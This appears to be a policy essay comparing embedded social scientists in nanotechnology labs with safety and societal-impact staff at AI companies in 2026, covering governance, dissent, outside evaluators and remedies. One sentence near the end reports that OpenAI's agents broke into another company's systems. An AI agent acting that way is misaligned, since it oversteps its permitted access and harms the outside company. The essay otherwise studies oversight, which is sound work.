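On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and other critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories argue that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accuse it of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, using "safety branding" to attract investors and employees, quietly weakening its pledges, and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests.

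Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week, including winners of the Nobel Prize, the Turing Award and the Fields Medal. Some signatories campaign for a halt to AI development, others, such as Guillaume Verdon, are known for wanting to accelerate it, and a few have founded AI companies. They agree that Anthropic's image is misleading, but they may not agree on what a safe company would do.

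The charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges is correct, but "quietly" is an unfair description of the February change, which Anthropic announced and Karnofsky defended at length in public. The charge that Anthropic is racing also has support. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the core business plan was recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build better AI, and that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did.

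Within five weeks, Anthropic did slow down somewhat on its own. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) reported that Amodei disclosed on 30 November that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, partly to improve security. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

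Both decisions belong on the fifth step of the scale, like OpenAI's delay of Astra, and again it is hard to say how much credit the safety staff deserve. The company had just faced a hostile public campaign, and according to a Techkoll summary of a *Financial Times* report (2026), advances in its AI had already led it to activate part of the scaling policy. Amodei still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The delays show that Anthropic can slow down without a binding rule, but its leaders can end them when they choose.

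### Pay and dissent

Anthropic's staff have criticised the company in public. In September 2026 a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger's reply is good evidence against capture, because a senior employee openly agreed with one of the company's harshest critics. Google reacted very differently to milder criticism in Gebru's paper.

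Coxon gave up his equity to leave, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. Few people can easily afford to do that at a company valued at about $1.76 trillion at the close of its first day of trading. The value then fell towards $1 trillion, so employees who own shares have recently seen how much they can lose. Even without any threat, a researcher may hesitate to publish an alarming result if it could reduce the savings of everyone in the office.

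A critic's post, summarised in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, alleges that Anthropic put concealed non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and retreated only after OpenAI was criticised for similar terms. In the October 2024 version of its scaling policy, Anthropic promised not to impose such terms in a way that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

That version also let staff report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, with a route to the board if the complaint concerned that officer. Such a channel works best when the rules are clear. An employee who thinks the company is moving too fast has less to report now that the commitment to pause is gone. Societal-impact staff have even less to report, because the policy covers catastrophic risks and not harms such as the loss of junior jobs.

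### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' interests with those of the people its conduct affects and with its stated public purpose. To help with this, it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report, adds that the Trust can stop company decisions.

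No nanotechnology laboratory had anything like this, and an independent board could protect safety staff from an executive who wanted to break up their team. But the Trust's majority has been fragile. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, described the board shortly before the company went public. The Trust chose four of the seven directors, but one of its seats was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the Trust and three others. Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

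The founders also gained a special share carrying 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He considers the Trust sound for corporate governance but not specialised in AI safety. The trustees choose their own successors, and the agreement that governs them is not public.

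The company's legal duty to the public is also loose. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) cites experts who said the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell, said the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone can compare the versions of Anthropic's scaling policy. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a changelog that lists five versions between February and July 2026. The company also archives the safety goals it has completed or changed. In February it set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed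 this goal in October, almost three months early. Outsiders can verify the dates and the wording, but Anthropic itself compared its results with those of the bounty participants.

Its risk reports are similar. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, and lists recent changes to the thresholds it uses for dangerous abilities. This candour is useful, but Anthropic also decides what to redact. Amodei conceded the problem in September, in a sentence quoted in Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026): "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

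Research on users is slowly becoming easier to check. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude's use, Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analyzed it. The groups could ask questions the company had not chosen, but they relied on it to collect the data properly. Outsiders still cannot tell which internal studies Anthropic left unpublished, or which recommendations its product teams rejected.

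The most promising step is admitting outside evaluators. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's, and by November they had started work. They get a desk, a badge and a laptop, and may come from organisations such as METR, which tests AI models, according to *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026). Their position is closer to that of the visitors in the STIR laboratories than to Viseu's, although they study safety rather than society at large. The STIR visitors could stay only as long as their hosts wanted them. Amodei has proposed a law requiring AI companies to admit evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to remove them after an unwelcome finding.

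## What the nanotechnology evidence predicts for AI companies

Most of the nanotechnology evidence comes from universities, which leaves open whether embedding works in a large company. The best test of this took place at Royal DSM, a Dutch science company with more than 22,000 employees. Flipse and colleagues used the STIR decision protocol there from October 2009 to February 2010, with public research funding.

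DSM selected five microbiologists, and all five agreed to take part, though they could have refused. They were working on using microbes to make a substance that at the time came from petroleum. Flipse interviewed each one 12 times. He added an economic perspective to the protocol because its social and technical questions did not cover everything a company considers. A confidentiality agreement protected the technical details and the participants' identities.

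One researcher changed how he communicated with management, and another organised a workshop on external communication and sustainability. Both are changes of procedure, the third step on the five-step scale. At first, most of the five saw the interviews as an extra task. By the end they described the interviews as part of their work, though one doubted this would be true for everybody.

DSM's managers agreed that the study had helped individuals, but had hoped for a clearer benefit to the whole company. Flipse and colleagues suggested linking social considerations to the company's performance indicators. They found that these considerations fitted well with how DSM managed its reputation, but warned that the method had to remain more than a public relations tool. A company can therefore host an embedded researcher and change some of its habits as a result, but it will want the research to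 benefit the business.

### The cases compared

The table gives the highest step supported by reasonable evidence. "Shared credit" means the host also had other strong reasons to act.

| Case | Who paid | Who set the agenda | Team size | Access | Power to delay | Highest step | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Not reported | Fisher | 1 | 33 months in the laboratory | None | 3 | Became the model for STIR |
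| Delft and Tempe | Public research funds | Schuurbiers | 1 | 12 weeks in each place | None | 3 | Study finished |
| STIR, 30 studies | Mainly the National Science Foundation | Visitor, with the scientists | Usually 1 | About 12 weeks | None | 3, perhaps 4 | Grant ended; method spread |
| DSM | Public research funds | Flipse | 1 | 12 interviews with each of 5 staff | None | 3 | Study finished |
| Arizona centre | National Science Foundation | The centre | Large, several universities | Mostly from outside | None | 4, by its director's account | Funding ended in 2016 |
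| Cornell | The facility, from a public grant | The facility | 1 | Daily for three years | None | 1 | Viseu left for another job |
| Berkeley | The centre, mostly from a public grant | Disputed | Two leaders and several students | A formal division of the centre | None | No change shown | Rabinow replaced, then resigned |
| Munich | A Bavarian research institute | The embedded team | About 6 to 10 | Four years of meetings and visits | None | 3 | Project finished |
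| Stanford | The university's AI institute | Review panel | At least 2 readers per proposal | Written plans | Could hold up a grant | 3, perhaps 4 | Still running in 2024 |
| Google, Ethical AI | Google | The team, within company review | About 12 | Staff | None | 5, shared credit | Google removed both leaders |
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | Microsoft | The team, for product groups | 30, later 7 | Staff | None | At most 3, disputed | Closed in 2023 |
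| OpenAI, Superalignment | OpenAI | The team's leaders | About 25 | Staff, short of compute | None | No change shown | Disbanded after ten months |
| OpenAI, safety staff in 2026 | OpenAI | Company leadership | Several teams | Staff | Can interrupt some activity after an alarm | 5, shared credit | Reorganised; continuing |
| Anthropic, Societal Impacts | Anthropic | The team | 9 | Staff, with data on users | None | 3 claimed, without examples | Became part of the Anthropic Institute |
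| Anthropic, safety staff | Anthropic | Company policy | Several teams | Staff | Test results could require a pause until February 2026 | 5, shared credit | Continuing |

Every case that reached the fifth step involved staff paid by an AI company. This seems to count against outside funding, but AI companies also make distinct decisions to train or release a model, and they can delay either one. A chemistry group usually has no equivalent of a launch date. Executives at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also had their own reasons to be cautious.

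Funding source is a better guide to how an arrangement ended. The externally funded projects mostly ran until their grants or studies finished. Among the groups that depended on their hosts, Rabinow lost his post, Google removed two team leaders, and Microsoft and OpenAI closed teams. The comparison is rough because the externally funded projects were often short and few of them seriously challenged their hosts, though Munich's team published a criticism of its host and stayed.

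### Procedures will change more often than directions

A company that embeds social scientists should expect new safety habits, documents and design features more often than new research goals. The evidence for this is fairly good. The laboratory studies report changes to waste disposal, protective clothing and a robot's data recorder, but only a few possible changes of research direction and no cancelled projects. Embedded researchers had good reason to report any cancellation they caused, so the absence of such reports suggests that they rarely or never caused one.

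Research did change direction in some cases where societal questions were raised early. At the University of Virginia, a psychologist helped supervise a student who had not yet chosen a topic. The Arizona centre paid for part of some science students' time, and their dissertations opened new areas of research. An AI company that wants similar results would have to involve social scientists before it decides what a model is for.

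The usual results in AI companies have also been modest, such as Google's removal of gendered pronouns from suggested emails. The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic are exceptions, and they show that AI staff can sometimes achieve more than the laboratory record suggests. But both companies still intended to finish the work they delayed, and neither changed its goal.

### Regular questions will achieve more than presence

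The STIR results support this prediction because only studies that used the decision protocol recorded changes in practice. Fisher concluded that policies should support "regular, structured, and non-prescriptive interactions" about concrete research activities. Viseu's three years at Cornell also suggest that a desk and a place at staff meetings are not enough.

The evidence is only moderately strong, because investigators chose whether to use the protocol and reported their own results. Fisher also thought the method needed more research before people used it for decisions outside laboratories.

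The AI cases fit the prediction loosely. Ethics staff told interviewers that joining a project early worked better than being consulted just before launch. Anthropic's scaling policy tied tests to particular decisions, and one set of tests led to stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4. But nobody has compared AI teams that hold regular conversations about their decisions with teams that only have an ethicist nearby. A large company could make that comparison cheaply by randomly assigning some teams to weekly conversations and asking outsiders to judge what changed.

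### Influence will fall as findings threaten the host's main goal

This is the best supported of the four predictions. The director of the Tempe laboratory thought changes lasted only when they related to the student's own research motivations. Schuurbiers observed that scientists' duties inside the research community often came before their wider responsibilities. Flipse and colleagues wrote that criticism at DSM had to stay "research tolerable", because going further could damage relations with management as well as researchers.

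The Berkeley centre's later history fits this pattern. According to EBRC's *Synberc (Synthetic Biology Research Center)*, the centre ran for ten years and its Policy & Practices group worked on biosafety, environmental regulation, ownership and leadership development. A synthetic biology centre can usefully work on all of these without asking whether its main research is worth doing. Rabinow's questions about power and human flourishing were much harder for the centre to accommodate.

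At Google, an executive ordered Gebru to withdraw a paper about the dangers of language models as they were becoming important to the company. Microsoft closed a fairly cooperative ethics team while competing with Google in search. OpenAI reportedly became reluctant to publish research on AI's negative economic effects. Each company had other explanations, but the pattern is hard to attribute to difficult personalities alone.

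This prediction needs refining because OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted the costly delays of 2026. OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company's systems, and Anthropic wanted better security for its next model. Staff are likely to have more influence when a danger also threatens the company than when the harm falls mainly on outsiders. A warning that a model can attack computers should therefore get more attention than a finding that it slowly removes junior jobs. Google's limits on face recognition come closest to a counterexample, but employees and outside critics were already protesting in that case.

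### Lone staff will drift towards outreach

Cornell's managers counted Viseu's clean-room training as outreach and made a database her main product. Doubleday felt similar pressure at Cambridge to produce something visible, and some later nanotechnology programmes gave their social scientists publicity work. Managers want such work because one person cannot do much research and they still need something to put in the annual report. But the detailed evidence comes from very few people, most of them unhappy with the arrangement.

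AI companies usually have teams of social scientists, so the prediction does not apply to them exactly. Oduro and Kneese describe a related problem in *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*. They write that technology companies often marginalise social scientists in teams outside or beside product development, and ask ethics staff to solve systemic problems without the necessary support. Such a team can produce good research that improves the company's reputation more than its products.

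Capture is therefore most likely in a small societal-impact group when the same executives control its pay, data and publications, and when the company can publicize the group's work without acting on it. Safety staff are harder to use only for publicity because the company needs their tests. They are more likely to be captured by coming to share the company's outlook, for example the belief that it must stay ahead because its competitors would be worse.

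### How far AI companies resemble nanotechnology laboratories

Published comparisons of nanotechnology and AI mostly concern national policy. In an article for The Conversation, Andrew Maynard and a co-author argued that nanotechnology had succeeded partly because its leaders consulted a wide range of scholars, activists, companies and officials. They thought AI was repeating nanotechnology's problems without learning from its experience. Their examples were that the White House had prioritised meetings with AI executives and that Senate hearings had favoured technical experts.

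The article is probably right that people can understand a technology's consequences without knowing how to build it. But Maynard helped lead the nanotechnology effort, and the article does not separate the effects of consultation from other reasons for the field's success. Nanotechnology might have avoided a backlash simply because no major accident happened. The Arizona centre's record also shows that a field can consult widely with little sign that its laboratories chose different research as a result.

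The two fields differ in several ways that affect the predictions.

University scientists normally want to publish, while AI companies keep much of their work secret. In *Field Theory*, Nelson (2026) argues that this secrecy is partly a commercial choice. She points out that companies withhold their training data, change models without warning, and can revoke researchers' access or charge more than they can afford. Secrecy makes insiders more valuable, but it also makes capture more likely because their employer can more easily hide disagreements with them.

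Shares in an AI company can be worth far more than a salary, and a damaging publication might reduce the value of everyone's holdings, which gives employees another reason to stay silent. But someone who has already sold a few million dollars' worth can afford to resign, which Viseu could not easily do as a junior researcher. Equity that people have yet to earn probably discourages criticism the most.

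A STIR study took 12 weeks, and the Arizona centre finished its book on nanotechnology and the brain in its sixth year. An AI company can change its plans several times over such periods. This pace favours permanent staff over visiting scholars, and quick tests over long studies. Building trust need not take years, though. Flipse and colleagues thought their weekly meetings had been enough to build a relationship that allowed for criticism.

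A nanotechnology laboratory makes many small decisions, while an AI company makes a few very large ones about computing power, training and release. A social scientist with access to the large decisions could achieve more than any STIR visitor did, but one who sits with the engineers may never influence those decisions. Wynne (2011), in *Lab Work Goes Social, and Vice Versa*, suggested using the STIR method higher up in institutions. Flipse and colleagues later moved it up one level, to researchers who planned experiments and left most of the laboratory work to others. In an AI company, it would have to move up several more levels to reach the people who make the large decisions.

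Safety staff at AI companies have technical expertise, so they don't have to spend months learning what their colleagues do, and they can often fix a problem themselves. This should give them more influence than a visiting social scientist has. It also makes them less independent, because they share their colleagues' training, friends and career prospects. The nanotechnology evidence therefore applies better to societal-impact staff, who are still a small minority and use different methods from their colleagues.

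The decision protocol works by making a person notice a choice, but AI agents now make many such choices. An embedded researcher could ask an agent the protocol's questions, though the agent's answers might not describe what produced its choice. There may also be no person to think the question over and return the next week with another option, as Fisher's student did.

This makes embedding social scientists at the bench less useful, and the useful conversations become those with the people who set agents' goals, permissions and limits. Those conversations could have larger effects, since one changed instruction can apply to thousands of agents at once. A nominal human supervisor is not an adequate substitute. Oduro and Kneese cite investigations of two self-driving car crashes, which found that the cars had suitable safety functions but the human operators rarely used them or hesitated to.

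### Money and publication

Outside funding is a sensible protection, but who distributes the money matters as much as where it comes from. The National Science Foundation ultimately paid for the work at both Cornell and Berkeley, but the hosts distributed the money. Viseu notes that Rabinow and Bennett described themselves as the only participants who depended exclusively on the Berkeley centre's money. In Munich, the ethicists' money did not pass through the host.

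Governments or foundations could pay social scientists to work inside AI companies, or the companies could contribute to a fund that somebody else controls. The main disadvantage is that a company has less reason to admit people it cannot direct. Neither arrangement would give the social scientists a say in what the company does.

A right to publish would address the disputes at Google and OpenAI more directly. Viseu published her account eight years after leaving Cornell, and wrote that she had waited until it felt "safe" for her career and her former colleagues. After eight years, much of a similar account from an AI company would be out of date. DSM's agreement suggests a workable compromise, in which the company protects specific technical secrets and people's identities but the researcher can publish a critical assessment. Contracts could give the company a short period to request deletions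 and let an outsider settle any disputes over them.

Some findings, such as instructions for an attack, should remain secret. But secrecy rules can protect institutions from criticism. Aidinoff and Kaiser, in *We've Been Here Before*, recount how, after the Second World War, the American government's rules on nuclear secrets became a way to silence critics. The critics' lawyers often could not see the information they needed.

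### Rotation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed resident inspectors at nuclear plants. It has traditionally kept at least two at each site and moved them after seven years at most, so that they do not become too close to the people they inspect. They can walk around the plant and attend meetings, but the commission, not the plant's owner, pays them and decides on their careers.

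Inspectors who work on site can still miss a problem. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had resident inspectors during the years when acid was eating a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel, and workers discovered the cavity in 2002.

Seven years would be too long in AI, since Anthropic is only about five years old. Terms of one or two years would be more reasonable, with overlapping appointments so that newcomers can learn from their predecessors. AI companies already move their ethics and safety staff often, but this doesn't protect the staff's independence because the company chooses when and where they move. Rotation protects independence only if an outside employer controls it and the inspector has a job to return to.

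### Power to delay and protected disclosure

Embedded researchers had no power to delay work in any of the nanotechnology cases, so those cases provide no evidence of how well such a power works. Stanford's panel could delay grants, and applicants answered its questions. Anthropic's former commitment to pause gave its testers more leverage, but the company removed it. OpenAI's board committee can delay a release, but its chairman would not say whether it had ever done so.

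The early history of genetic engineering is more encouraging. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, set up a board of local researchers, doctors, officials and other citizens to consider experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Aidinoff and Kaiser report that the board met in public twice a week that autumn, while the city threatened a complete ban. The board asked for regular inspections and a local biohazards committee, which went further than the federal rules. The city council unanimously adopted the resulting ordinance in February 1977, and Cambridge soon became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

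Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would probably have attracted biotechnology companies anyway. Still, the case shows that a delay controlled by outsiders need not ruin a field. AI companies would more readily accept an evaluator with the power to postpone a release for a fixed period than one with a permanent veto, and the evaluator might be more willing to use that power. The evaluator should not depend on the company's executives, who could otherwise replace anyone who used it too often.

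Protected disclosure is much less burdensome. It would let staff take a concern to a regulator or another outside body without losing their jobs or equity. It needs to cover more than breaches of a company's own safety policy, because harm to workers or users often doesn't breach that policy. It also needs a recipient who will act. The National Science Foundation said it met researchers at the Berkeley centre every quarter to discuss matters such as biosafety, according to the report that GMWatch reprinted. Rabinow still took his complaints to a newspaper, after the foundation had recommended a change of leadership.

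### External evaluators

AI companies have taken external testing further than any other remedy. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models from several developers, sometimes before release and with access that ordinary customers do not have.

A government institute pays its own staff, can publish unwelcome results and can compare models from different companies. Its access is well suited to measuring what a model can do, but much less useful for learning which warnings managers ignored or why they chose a release date.

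The strongest argument for insiders is that outsiders often learn about a decision too late to influence it and may not know what to ask for. Oye and his co-authors similarly complained that the separate nanotechnology centres were too far from the laboratories. Members of the Munich team discovered that consultations with nurses were mostly reassurance because they were in the room to see them. Schuurbiers also thought that working with scientists might change them more effectively than criticising them from outside, since scientists have to be willing to rethink their own practices.

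The argument convincingly supports giving people access, but it does not show that the company should employ them. A resident inspector learns about the work as it happens and is paid by an outside body. Anthropic's embedded evaluators have a similar arrangement, though the company admits them voluntarily. Their position would be much stronger if the law guaranteed their access and let them attend the meetings where executives decide on training and release. Some of them should be social scientists, because the present evaluators concentrate on safety, and tests for dangerous abilities may never reveal a company's effects on work or public life.
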